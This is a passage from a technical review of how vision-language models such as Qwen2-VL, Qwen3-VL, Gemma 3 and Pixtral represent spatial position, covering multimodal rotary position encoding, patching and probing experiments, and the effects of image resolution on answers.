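The fastest height pair turns by 56° between the top and bottom rows of a 32×32 grid. The fastest width pair turns by only 0.3° between the left and right columns, which changes the cosine by less than 0.006. One-dimensional RoPE, by comparison, turns its fastest pair by 57° between horizontal neighbours. Unless a head has very large values in the width pairs, M-RoPE gives Qwen2-VL information about which of two visual tokens is higher but almost none about which is further left. The language model must get horizontal position mainly from the encoder's output or from the order of the sequence.

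The Qwen2-VL report includes a small comparison consistent with this. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model once with each kind of RoPE. M-RoPE scored 4.2 points higher on a benchmark of mathematics with images and 0.8 to 2.4 points higher on three video benchmarks. It scored 0.8 points lower on RealWorldQA, which the report describes as a test of real-world spatial comprehension. Scores on documents and charts changed by at most half a point. The clearest benefit was for video, where the time index matters. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the width speeds, and the benchmarks may not require precise positions.

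Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for changing this allocation in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*. Time occupies only the fastest pairs, so attention falls off quickly over a long video. Height and width also get separate ranges of speed, so attention changes with distance at different rates along the two axes, which may make consistent spatial relations harder to learn. Earlier proposals such as VideoRoPE and *HoPE* (2025) had moved time to the slow pairs. Huang and colleagues object that this moves height and width to the fast pairs, leaving them without slow pairs for relations across larger distances.

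They propose interleaving, which assigns the pairs to time, height and width in turn, so that each axis gets both fast and slow pairs. With the same base, the fastest height pair would turn by 46° per row. The fastest width pair would turn by 37° per column, more than 3,000 times as fast as in Qwen2-VL. A second proposal gives each axis its own attention heads. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) also recommends interleaving, for finding buttons and other elements on a screen. Its argument is based on the imbalance between height and width rather than on long videos.

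Interleaving leaves attention between text tokens unchanged, which seems to matter. In a later version of their paper, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report trying a smaller base for the spatial axes, since an image has far fewer rows and columns than a long text has tokens. Performance fell on most benchmarks, which they take as evidence that a VLM should keep the position encoding its language model learned from text.

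### From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL

Qwen2.5-VL kept the rule that turns image size into a token count, as Zhao and colleagues note, but reduced the encoder's computation on large images. In 28 of its 32 layers, each patch attends only to patches in the same window of 112×112 pixels, or 4×4 visual tokens. The other four layers, spaced evenly through the encoder, allow attention across the whole image. An 896×896-pixel image has 64 windows, which act like very small tiles for the first seven layers. The eighth layer connects them, whereas the encoders in LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL never connect their tiles. Qwen2.5-VL also tied the time index in videos to actual time.

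Qwen3-VL changed more. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, its language model uses interleaved M-RoPE and marks time in videos with written timestamps such as "3.0 seconds" instead of time indices tied to the clock. The new SigLIP-2 encoder combines two-dimensional RoPE with a position table resized to fit each image. A blank image therefore no longer produces identical visual tokens, and the finding that position information is faint in Qwen2-VL's encoder may not hold for Qwen3-VL.

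For DeepStack, the model takes features from three levels of the encoder, and a separate small network for each level merges its 2×2 blocks. It then adds the results to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + M_ℓ(f_ℓ), for ℓ = 1, 2, 3,

where h_ℓ is the visual token's vector at layer ℓ, f_ℓ the features from one encoder level and M_ℓ the merging network. Because this is an addition, the indices stay the same. The intermediate features may also give the language model local detail that the encoder's final output has lost. A linear probe on that final output can therefore underestimate how much location reaches the language model.

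Qwen3-VL introduced the new encoder, the interleaving and DeepStack together. If a spatial test gives different results for Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, any of these changes or the new training data could explain the difference.

### Removing position from one kind of attention at a time

M-RoPE affects attention between visual tokens, where its indices describe a real spatial relation. It also affects attention between text and visual tokens, where the relation exists only because of the numbering, since a word has no row or column. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this artificial relation helps the model connect words with image regions.

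Simply choosing better indices for the visual tokens can't separate the two effects. For a text token x and visual tokens a and b with indices p_x, p_a and p_b, the rotations satisfy

R(p_b − p_a) = R(p_a − p_x)ᵀ R(p_b − p_x).

Location is irrelevant to the text token only if both rotations on the right are the same. But the first one is reversed, so equal rotations cancel, and a and b also lose their positions relative to each other. A method called Circle-RoPE places all visual tokens at an equal distance from the text, but this doesn't make location irrelevant, because tokens in different directions still produce different rotations.

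Liu and colleagues therefore gave each visual token two sets of indices, so that each kind of attention could use either set. The original set is (p, p + r, p + c). The neutral set is (p, p, p), the same for every visual token in the image. This gives four settings, which they applied both to the released Qwen3-VL models without retraining and to new models trained under each setting. The table shows results for the 4B size. "Spatial" is the average over four benchmarks of spatial questions, and the box columns give the share of predicted boxes with an IoU above 0.5 or 0.9.

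| Location kept in attention between | Released: spatial | Released: boxes 0.5 | Released: boxes 0.9 | Trained anew: spatial | Trained anew: boxes 0.5 | Trained anew: boxes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image, image and image | 49.4 | 87.1 | 56.0 | 38.0 | 86.4 | 28.0 |
| Image and image only | 49.7 | 87.0 | 55.7 | 39.3 | 86.5 | 29.2 |
| Text and image only | 47.0 | 16.3 | 0.8 | 38.8 | 85.9 | 23.9 |
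| Neither | 47.2 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 38.3 | 86.2 | 26.2 |

In the released model, removing location from attention between text and image made almost no difference. Removing it from attention between visual tokens made the predicted boxes far less accurate. In the 8B model, the share of boxes scoring above 0.5 fell even further, from 86.1% to 5.3%. But accuracy on spatial questions fell by only 2.4 points in the 4B model. Removing an object's tokens from Qwen2.5-VL, as described earlier, similarly harmed the boxes much more than the answers to spatial questions.

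Models trained anew without location in attention between visual tokens still produced 85.9% of boxes with an IoU above 0.5. They still had position information from the encoder and token order from the causal mask, and evidently learned to rely on these sources. The collapse in the released model therefore shows that it depended on M-RoPE, but not that a VLM needs M-RoPE to find an object. M-RoPE seems to matter more for precision, since the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.9 fell from 28.0% to 23.9%.

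Part of the collapse may also come from unfamiliar input, because the released model was not trained on images whose tokens all share one position. But general disruption can't explain the whole collapse, because the average over ten general benchmarks fell by only 7 points, from 75.9 to 68.9.

Liu and colleagues conclude that location in attention between text and image brings little benefit and can do harm. The claim of little benefit is well supported for Qwen3-VL, but the evidence of harm is weaker. Removing location from this attention raised the share of very precise boxes by 1.2 points at both the 2B and 4B sizes, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.7 over three training runs. With the position schemes of VideoRoPE and HoPE, the gains were larger, between 1.4 and 9.1 points, but each of those comparisons used a single training run.

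These results may not apply to Qwen2-VL, because Qwen3-VL interleaves rotation speeds across the three position indices. In Qwen2-VL, the width index barely rotates queries and keys within an image, so neutralizing it should have little effect in either kind of attention, and less than neutralizing the height index. Testing the two indices separately would show whether this reading of the configuration is right.

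### Keeping text at a constant distance from the image

The neutral indices remove differences between places in the image, but the distance from the image to each new text token still grows as the text gets longer. In the 32×32 example, the first text token after the image has index p + 32, and the thousandth has p + 1,031. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Distance*, found that the share of attention on the image drops sharply as the distance between image and question grows. They call this visual fading and attribute it partly to RoPE.

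Chen and colleagues start from RoPE's falling upper bound on attention scores, which proves little about the scores themselves, as the section on LLaVA-NeXT explained. They also acknowledge that a longer text contains more tokens that compete with the image for attention. The better evidence comes from training models with a different position scheme.

The DIPE scheme leaves attention within the text and within the image unchanged. But when a text token attends to the image, the model rotates the token's query as if the token were the first in its stretch of text. In the example, the first and the thousandth text token both use position p + 32 when attending to the image. The model computes the two kinds of attention separately and then combines them with the usual normalization, so more attention to the image still means less to the text. The keys don't change, so the model can reuse those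 stored from earlier steps.

Across 19 benchmarks with long contexts, DIPE raised accuracy by an average of 4.10% over M-RoPE without worsening results with short contexts. The amount of competing text was the same for both methods, so it alone can't explain the gap. The main models in these tests combined the language model Qwen2.5-3B with a SigLIP-2 encoder and used much less training data than Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL may have learned to compensate for distance on its own.

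DIPE keeps the distance between text and image constant over time, but a text token still has a different offset to each place in the image. With Liu and colleagues' neutral indices, a text token has the same offset to every place in the image, but that offset changes over time. The two methods should be compatible.

### Adapting tools built for a fixed grid

A script for LLaVA-1.5 can place image token n in row ⌊n/24⌋. For Qwen2-VL, the script has to get the number of columns, C, from the preprocessing software for each image. Token n is then in row ⌊n/C⌋ and column n mod C, counting from zero. Attribution maps also need the correct C, or they come out sheared. So do searches for heads that link vertical neighbours, because those neighbours are C positions apart instead of a fixed 24. Sorting attention by difference in row and column makes it comparable across images.

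Linear probes also need a new target. A probe with one class for each of 24 rows does not work when the number of rows varies, so it should predict the token's position as a fraction of the image's height and width, or the researcher should keep all images at one size. In either case, the probe will not recover the M-RoPE indices directly. M-RoPE rotates queries and keys but adds nothing to the vectors passed from layer to layer, so a probe on those vectors can detect only position information that came from the encoder or that attention has since added.

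When visual tokens are deleted, the remaining ones should keep their original three position indices, and the text should keep the indices it had after the full image. Renumbering them would change the encoded positions of objects in the image and place the question closer to the image. Replacing a token with an average vector avoids this problem because every position stays occupied.

Moving tokens, however, is more informative in Qwen2-VL than in LLaVA-1.5, where the shuffling experiments changed a token's position number and its place in the causal order together. With M-RoPE, a researcher can move a token within the sequence while keeping its height and width indices, or change the indices while keeping the sequence order. If the predicted box follows the changed indices, the model is using M-RoPE. If the box stays where it was, the location comes from the encoder's content or from the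 order of the tokens.

Rounding can complicate activation patching by giving two photographs of slightly different shape different token grids. This affects even patches to text tokens alone, because the longer side of the grid determines how far the text is from the image. The choice of vector also matters, because a vector taken between layers gets the position indices of its new location when the model computes the next key, whereas a stored key has already been rotated using the indices of its old location. Completely replacing an object's visual information in Qwen3-VL requires changing it at the language model's input and at each of the three layers where DeepStack adds features.

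## Gemma 3, Qwen and Pixtral: where information about object order comes from

To tell which of three squares is left of the green one, a VLM needs information about their order. That information could be in the vectors that leave the vision encoder, or the language model could work it out from those vectors' positions in the sequence. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* tests this with the same patching experiments on five models: Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral-12B. Gemma takes images at a fixed square size, the other four use native dynamic resolution, and none of them uses tiles in these tests. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and Cui, Prakash and colleagues later revised it to use 100 image pairs per test instead of 50 for every model except Pixtral.

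### Three squares and a one-word answer

The simplest images show three coloured squares of equal size, evenly spaced in a row or column. The model completes a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Other image sets use coloured shapes, small pictures of objects such as apples and bells, or composite photographs from What'sUp, a benchmark of household objects in controlled positions. The patching experiments use only image pairs for which the model answers both questions correctly.

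One experiment patches the vector at the last word of the prompt, replacing it with the vector from a second prompt. For example, the original image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the question asks for the colour of the left square. The second image has other colours, with black on the right, and its question asks for the colour of the right square. If the model still answers "red" after patching, the patch had no effect. If it answers "blue", the vector carried the instruction to pick the third square, and if it answers "black", the vector carried the colour itself.

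In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, patches up to layer 19 left the answer at "red". Patches at layers 20–22 changed it to "blue", and patches at later layers changed it to "black". So the model selects a position before it retrieves the colour. All five models went through the same stages. In Qwen3-VL, which has 36 layers, the middle stage was at layers 22–25.

This shows that the models use information about object order, but not where that information comes from. To find out, the researchers trained linear probes to classify the squares' visual tokens as left, middle or right, using the tokens immediately after the connector. After training on 90 images, the probes were almost perfect on 30 new ones. When applied to background tokens, which were not used in training, the probes gave whole strips of the image the same label. For example, they also labelled tokens above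 and below the left square as "left".

Cui, Prakash and colleagues suggest that background tokens encode the order of nearby objects. A simpler explanation is that each token encodes its own column. A probe that separates the squares by column will give every token in a column the same label, whether or not the token has any information about a square. Squares on a diagonal produced diagonal strips, which fits this explanation too, because a linear probe can add a token's row and column. The strips alone therefore don't show that background tokens contain information about the objects.

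### Swapping the squares with and without their background

The main patching experiment separates a vector's content from its position in the sequence. It uses one image with red on the left, green in the middle and blue on the right, and a second image with red and blue swapped. The researchers copy the vectors for the second image's red square, which the encoder processed on the right, into the first image's left-hand sequence slots, and those for its blue square into the right-hand slots. Red is still on the left and blue on the right, but the vectors for both now carry position information from the opposite side.

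If the model relies on the slots, it will still answer that the square to the left of green is red, but if it relies on the position information inside the vectors, it will answer blue.

Swapping the squares together with their strips of background reliably changed the answer, but swapping only the squares did not. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the strip swap worked at the language model's input and at layers up to 24. The information the encoder put into the vectors can therefore override the slots, but only if the background moves with the squares. Fifteen photographic backgrounds gave the same pattern as the plain one.

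However, the size of the swap differs between the models. In both Qwen generations, each strip is four tokens wide on a grid twelve tokens wide, so the two strips cover two thirds of the image's columns. They cover 38% in Gemma and 27% in Pixtral. Swapping the background strips but not the squares would be a useful control, because it would show whether the squares' own vectors contribute anything.

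Gemma is an exception for vertical layouts. Swapping strips at the encoder's output changed its answers for squares in a row but not for squares in a column. The researchers' probes read vertical order from Gemma's encoder as well as they read horizontal order. This suggests that the information is present but the language model uses another source, though the researchers take the swap result as a sign that the encoder's output lacks vertical order.

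Information about object order could come from the token sequence itself. In a row-by-row sequence, every token of an upper square comes before every token of a lower one, while the tokens of two squares in the same row are interleaved. On Gemma's 16×16 grid, the centres of adjacent squares are 96 positions apart in the sequence if the squares are stacked vertically, but six if they are side by side. Vertical order is therefore easier to recover from the sequence.

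Qwen2-VL also showed stronger order signals in its middle language-model layers for vertical layouts. Its position indices may contribute to this, because the height index rotates queries and keys much more than the width index does. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

### Removing the encoder's information about order

To see what the language model can do on its own, the researchers replaced each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of an image. They took the background vectors from an empty image. Accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma. Random guessing would give 33%.

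They then swapped only the squares, as before. This time the answer changed in Qwen2-VL-7B when the swap was made at layers 11–20. The squares carried no order information at the input, so the language model must have added it by those layers. Further tests with shifted layouts indicated that the order information added by the language model is almost purely relative ("first", "last"), while the encoder supplies both relative order and absolute location.

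The removal was probably more complete in Qwen2-VL than in Gemma. As the previous section explained, Qwen2-VL produces identical visual tokens for an empty image. Gemma's position table adds position information to every patch, even in a blank image, so its language model could still have used the background tokens around a square to locate it.

### Where Qwen3-VL and Pixtral differ

The table compares four of the five models. It omits Qwen2-VL-2B, which has the same encoder as the 7B version. The last column gives accuracy on COCO-spatial, a set of questions about photographs. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly with the two options in both orders, so guessing gives 25%.

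| Model | Squares | Squares, encoder order removed | Strip swap works from | Language model's own order | COCO-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 60% | visual embeddings | layers 11–20 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 57% | visual embeddings (rows only) | middle layers | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | – | layer 1 | layers 12–23 | 99% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% | 41% | layer 8 | layers 8–17 | 90% |

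In Qwen3-VL, a swap at the input had no effect, but a swap from layer 1 onward changed the answer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues attribute this to DeepStack, which adds visual features after the input that a swap there doesn't change. This explanation is convincing because the language model's own order signal appears only at layer 12.

In Pixtral, the strip swap worked only at layers 8–17, and even there the effect was weak for squares in a column. Swapping the squares alone worked at these same layers once the encoder's order information was gone. The researchers conclude that Pixtral's language model seems to compute the order itself, with little help from the encoder, and that this could explain its low accuracy of about 55% on the squares.

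Other results in the same paper make this account doubtful. If the encoder contributed little, swapping only the squares should work equally well before and after removing the encoder's order information, but it worked only afterwards. Something in the original background apparently kept the answer from changing. The evidence is also limited, since the main Pixtral tests used 50 pairs and some of the tests after removal used very few.

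Pixtral also answers 90% of the COCO-spatial questions correctly, far more than Gemma, so its trouble with the squares does not indicate a general weakness in spatial questions. The test images may be part of the problem, because Pixtral's were only 240 pixels a side, with squares 32 pixels wide, compared with 56 pixels for Qwen2-VL. The questions also differed, as the squares task required a colour as the answer, while COCO-spatial offers two relations to choose from.

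A further experiment on those photographs suggests that Pixtral does use position information from its encoder. The researchers strengthened the directions that their probes had found by changing every visual token e at the input:

e ← e + Σᵢ αᵢwᵢ,

where wᵢ is the probe's direction for position i and αᵢ sets the strength. With one fixed strength, this corrected 27% of Pixtral's 44 errors, compared with 2% for random directions. If the encoder's signal played almost no role, strengthening it should not have helped that much.

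The same method corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, which is the paper's main result. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the best strength for each question. When they applied a single strength to all questions, including those the models had already answered correctly, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the change corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

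How a model handles image size does not predict these results. Gemma and Qwen2-VL use different schemes but behave alike for squares in a row. Qwen2-VL and Pixtral behave differently, even though both encode images at close to their original size. Pixtral is the only one of the five models with row separators, but the experiments did not test their effect by removing or moving them.

### When position becomes readable inside the encoder

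The encoders differ in the layer at which position becomes available. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish left, middle and right positions at several layers of two encoders.

| Encoder layer | Gemma 3 (position table) | Qwen2-VL-7B (two-dimensional RoPE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 91% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

This is what one would expect, since a position table marks each patch at the input and RoPE acts only through attention.

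To separate a square's order (such as last of three) from its location (such as column 8), the researchers used two shifted layouts, with the right-hand square of one exactly where the left-hand square of the other was. A probe that uses only location must get the square in this shared place wrong in one of the layouts, so it can be right about at most five sixths (83%) of all squares. At layer 0, a probe trained on both layouts reached 81% in Gemma, close to that limit. By layer 10, accuracy was 99% in Gemma and nearly 100% in Qwen2-VL. The attention layers therefore add information about order in both encoders, and Gemma's early advantage is only in location.

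In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in encoders outside VLMs. They compared four encoders that use a position table with four that use RoPE. They shuffled the patches but left the position information attached to the slots, so that image content would not reveal location.

In the encoders with a table, a small set of features carried much of the position information. The researchers found them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In their main model, these were about 20 of 3,840 features, most of them tied to one or two adjacent rows or columns. Setting them to zero reduced a probe's accuracy at finding a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, and later layers did not restore the lost information. But the autoencoder reproduces the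 vectors imperfectly. Adding back the part it had missed raised the probe's accuracy to between 57% and 93% across the four models, so these features don't hold all of the position information.

Encoders with RoPE had no comparable features. They compute position again in every layer, so they can recover it if it is lost. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six of twelve layers, the later layers rebuilt 50–71% of the spatial structure. Rotations encode only the offsets between patches, so absolute location needs a reference point, which the edge of the image seems to provide. At the fifth layer, probes correctly identified the row or column of 95–100% of border patches, but only 14–56% of patches further inside.

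Erasing position information at one layer of a RoPE encoder may have little effect because later layers restore it, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model can work without position information.

One of the encoders in this comparison used both a position table and rotations, as Qwen3-VL's encoder does. The table shaped its early layers, and the rotations shaped its late ones. Mannes and colleagues measured how closely the similarity of two patches follows their distance on the grid, where 1 is a perfect match. At the last layer, this value was 0.43 with both methods, 0.42 without the table and 0.09 without the rotations. Qwen3-VL's final encoder output may likewise depend mostly on the rotations, and the earlier features it passes on through DeepStack may depend more on the table. This is only a hypothesis, because the encoders in the comparison were small and processed 224-pixel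 images.

The type of position encoding cannot explain the difference between Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, because both encoders use two-dimensional RoPE. Unlike Pixtral, Qwen2-VL merges patches before the language model. The two also differ in their language models, their training and the size of the strips in the test.

### Disabling position in the encoder or the language model

In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources more directly by shuffling position information in one component at a time. They tested on What'sUp, on spatial questions about COCO images, and on a control set of questions about object attributes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

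| Model | Positions shuffled | What'sUp | COCO | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 86.7 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| | encoder | 9.0 | 34.9 | 85.9 |
| | language model, rows and columns | 80.8 | 76.8 | 90.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | none | 98.7 | 86.6 | 94.3 |
| | encoder | 12.3 | 23.9 | 95.8 |
| | language model, text only | 97.7 | 72.5 | 94.3 |
| Mono-InternVL-2B | none | 37.5 | 31.3 | 80.1 |
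| | encoder | 22.5 | 16.3 | 72.8 |
| | language model, text only | 9.5 | 18.1 | 75.3 |

Shuffling the encoder's positions ruined the spatial answers of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL but had little effect on attribute questions, so the damage was specific to location. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder uses a position table and Qwen2.5-VL's uses RoPE, so the result does not depend on the type of encoding.

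The comparison with the language model is uneven because, according to the table's caption, most of the language-model tests changed the positions of text tokens but not visual tokens. The paper's text describes one of these tests differently, so the exact set-up is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL, one usable test shuffled the row and column indices of both text and visual tokens, but kept the time indices and the order of the sequence the same. It lowered scores by 6 points on What'sUp and 11 on COCO. Shuffling the time indices as well reduced every score to below 3%, including the attribute score, which suggests that the language model had stopped working normally.

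Zhang and colleagues conclude that spatial understanding depends more on position encoding in the encoder than in the language model. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL support this conclusion. It also agrees with the Qwen3-VL test in the previous section, where removing location from the language model's attention hurt bounding boxes much more than spatial answers. Mono-InternVL, which trains vision and language within one network, is a possible exception. Its What'sUp score fell 28 points after the change to the language model and 15 after the change to the encoder, although the score was low to begin with.

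### Answering without the object's own tokens

If the background carries usable position information, a model should be able to answer some spatial questions without the object's tokens. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the object's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and found that this hardly affected the model's answers about spatial relations.

Also replacing a one-token-wide ring of background around the object lowered relation accuracy from 96.1% to 89.7%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 94.5%. The tokens next to the object therefore seem to contain information that helps the model relate it to other things, which agrees with the strip swap results.

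But the model may be inferring the removed object's position from other cues. Liu and colleagues removed one object at a time, and many of the photographs show only two, so if the plate is on the right, the missing cup is probably on the left. The patch of average vectors may also mark where the object was. Removing both objects at once, or adding a third object that the question doesn't mention, would make the position harder to infer from these cues.

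The same paper also gives evidence that the object's slots still matter. Blocking the prompt and answer from attending to these slots in all layers harmed relation answers more than any block limited to a few layers. In the replacement test, the average vectors still occupied the slots and could collect information from their surroundings as they passed through the language model. The all-layer block prevents the prompt and answer from reading that information from the slots.

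In Qwen2.5-VL, position also became readable well before the answer did. The position probe peaked at layer 10. The researchers also applied the model's output layer to the vector at the end of the prompt in each layer, to see which answer ranked highest at that depth. Accuracy stayed near chance in the early layers and rose sharply only after layer 19. This fits the delay between finding a position and retrieving a colour in the three-square tests. LLaVA-7B offers no useful comparison because it answered 24.8% of these four-option questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

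### Spatial IDs in eleven models

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that very different VLMs share a way of representing location. They studied eleven models from the LLaVA, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, which together use all three ways of handling image size.

Kang and colleagues first mirrored photographs and copied vectors from the mirrored run into the original one. Copying the vectors of visual tokens changed the answer when done in early layers, and copying those of text tokens changed it when done in later layers. For the words that name the objects, such as "dog", copying had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers. They infer that the model stores an object's location in the vector of its name and continues the reasoning there.

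To isolate this location signal, they placed objects at each point of a 4×4 grid. Let φ(o, p) be the vector of the word for object o when the object is at location p, and φ̄(o) its average over all 16 locations. The spatial ID of location p is

Δ(p) = average over o of [φ(o, p) − φ̄(o)].

Subtracting the average removes most of the information about the object itself from the vector. The IDs formed an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction. But in some models the two directions were strongly correlated, which suggests that these models don't fully separate them.

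The researchers then added the ID of one side to an object's name and subtracted the ID of the other. This reversed the preferred answer for about 65% of questions in the median model, compared with 30% for random vectors of the same length, so the IDs clearly have an effect of their own. But the added vectors were five times as long as the original one, and such a large change can disturb a model in other ways, as it did with the random vectors.

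Kang and colleagues also give an informal proof that spatial IDs should arise in any VLM with position encoding. It assumes that the visual token at location p is a sum of three parts,

x_p = s_p + Pψ(p) + ε_p,

where s_p is the content, ψ(p) describes the location, P maps it into the token's vector and ε_p is a small error. It also assumes that the object's name attends almost entirely to the one token that shows the object. Attention then copies that token into the name after multiplying it by two fixed matrices, W_V and W_out. Subtracting the average over all locations cancels the content, which leaves

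Δ(p) ≈ M(ψ(p) − ψ̄), with M = W_out W_V P.

The ID is thus a linear function of location and the same for every object.

Kang and colleagues call both assumptions very weak. That is fair for the first assumption when the encoder has a position table, which adds a location vector to each patch. RoPE adds no such vector, and in Qwen2-VL location cannot be read out at the first encoder layer. The assumption can still hold for the encoder's output, but only because attention has added location information, a step the proof assumes without justification. The second assumption is also doubtful, because real objects cover many tokens and the strip swap suggests that the model uses the background too.

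As empirical support, the paper shows that a linear map from the position encodings to the spatial IDs accounts for 85–90% of the variation in the IDs in three models. This doesn't establish that the IDs come from the position encodings, because both describe the same regular grid and would probably fit well even if the language model rebuilt the grid from the token sequence. The paper also finds similar IDs for time in two video models that have no explicit time encoding, so such IDs can evidently arise in ways other than the one in the proof.

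The experiments are good evidence that many VLMs store location in a similar form in the language model's middle layers, but they provide much less evidence about how that information gets there.

### Does the language model rebuild position in LLaVA and InternVL?

Cui, Prakash and colleagues consider the vision encoder the main source of information about object order in most of the models they studied. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, however, concluded from their probes that the language models in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 reconstruct position themselves.

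The encoder's output may still carry a rough location even though probes do poorly there, and the three-square probes needed only a rough location. A rise in probe accuracy within the language model also doesn't show where the information about order comes from, because Liu and colleagues found the same rise in Qwen2.5-VL, where shuffling the encoder's positions makes spatial answers much less accurate.

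The intervention results agree more closely than the conclusions. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied an object's tokens into the ring around it, the predicted box followed the slots. Swapping only the squares in the five-model study gave a similar result. The answer usually still followed the slots, and it changed only when the background moved too.

It remains unclear how the language model determines where a slot is. It could use the slot's place in the sequence or position information from the encoder in the surrounding background tokens. The box experiment cannot distinguish between these because the background beyond the ring stayed where it was, so both sources indicated the same location.

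The task may matter as well. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked for bounding boxes, which need precise edges, whereas answering "left" or "right" needs only a rough comparison of positions. Liu and colleagues identified the 50 most important attention heads for each task and found that only three to seven were shared, depending on the model. A model could get the rough order of objects from its encoder and still use the token sequence to place a box precisely.

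There is strong evidence that the encoder is the main source of order in Qwen2-VL and, for horizontal layouts, in Gemma, because swapping the strips at the language model's input changes the answer. The evidence for reconstruction in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 is weaker, since it comes mainly from probes. But the five-model study includes neither of them, and its results for Pixtral and for Gemma's vertical layouts show that the balance between the encoder and reconstruction can differ between models and even between directions. The missing experiment is a strip swap in LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL-3.5 with tiling switched off, followed by both a left-or-right question and a request for a bounding box. If the left-or-right answer changed but the box stayed in place, both groups would be right about the task they studied.

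## One model at several resolutions: what changes when the token grid changes

Showing one model the same image at several sizes isolates the effect of resolution better than comparing different models, because the weights stay the same. These tests show that answers are surprisingly sensitive to the token grid. They reveal much less about the layers and attention heads that produce those answers, and the best causal evidence comes from a model that splits images into tiles.

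### One pixel across a configuration boundary

Preprocessing sorts images of any size into a limited number of visual configurations, each with its own internal image size, tiling and token grid. At certain sizes, one extra pixel switches the configuration. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, call these thresholds configuration boundaries. In one of their examples, a one-pixel change in height makes MiniCPM-V-4.5, an open model, cut a photograph into two tiles instead of four, and its answer changes from "24", the number below the name "LOPEZ", to "1".

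Models with native dynamic resolution also change their token grid at certain image sizes, but in smaller steps. Qwen3-VL rounds each side of an image to a multiple of 32 pixels. A photograph 900 pixels high and 1,199 wide gets a grid of 28 rows and 37 columns, and one more pixel of width adds a 38th column. The software shrinks the 1,199-pixel width to 1,184 pixels but stretches the 1,200-pixel width to 1,216, so most patch boundaries fall in slightly different places.

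To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues made two pairs of images from each source image. The images in each pair differ by one pixel in height or width. In the crossing pair, that pixel switches the configuration, while in the control pair, which has nearly the same size, it does not. A flip means that the model answers correctly for one image of a pair and incorrectly for the other. The measure of interest is

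excess = flip rate in crossing pairs − flip rate in control pairs.

The excess averaged 5.59 percentage points across seven models and four benchmarks. It was positive in 27 of the 28 model-benchmark pairs, and in 19 of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. It was largest for questions about scanned documents (7.32 points) and smallest for general questions about photographs (3.84 points), as expected if small details are the most vulnerable.

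InternVL3-8B had the largest excess, at 10.47 points, but this figure is unreliable because the InternVL models had between 22 and 95 questions per benchmark, compared with 256 or 512 for the others. On charts, InternVL3's excess of 9.09 points is two questions out of 22. Without the two InternVL models, the average excess is 4.9 points, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

### The same image in two configurations

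A one-pixel resize changes both the image and the configuration. To separate their effects, Lin and colleagues ran both images of each crossing pair in both configurations, so they could vary either the image or the configuration while holding the other fixed. In all four models tested this way, switching the configuration flipped more answers than switching the image, by 3.56 to 7.93 points.

The processing therefore causes errors even when the image file stays the same. But this test doesn't separate the effects of the choices combined in a configuration. When Qwen3-VL's token grid gains a column, the resampled pixels, patch boundaries and position indices all change. In a tiled model, the tile borders move as well.

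The number of tokens is probably not the main cause. The table compares the larger configuration of each pair with the smaller one, then shows what happened when both images had to use the larger configuration instead of the one preprocessing would have selected. The token increases are calculated from the average savings and costs that Lin and colleagues report.

| Model | Excess flips at a boundary | Extra tokens in the larger configuration | Change in flips, both images in larger | Change in accuracy, both in larger |
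|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.76 | 7% | −4.05 | −0.02 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 4.88 | 121% | −7.03 | +3.03 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 5.52 | 63% | −6.74 | +2.00 |
| InternVL3-8B | 10.47 | 158% | −7.38 | +0.70 |

Qwen3-VL's excess is only about a point below MiniCPM's, although its token count barely changes while MiniCPM's more than doubles. Using one configuration for both images made the answers more consistent in all four models. Accuracy improved only in the three tiled models, where the larger configuration supplies many more tokens. In Qwen3-VL, accuracy fell slightly whether the common configuration was the larger or the smaller one.

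### Errors in which the target stays readable

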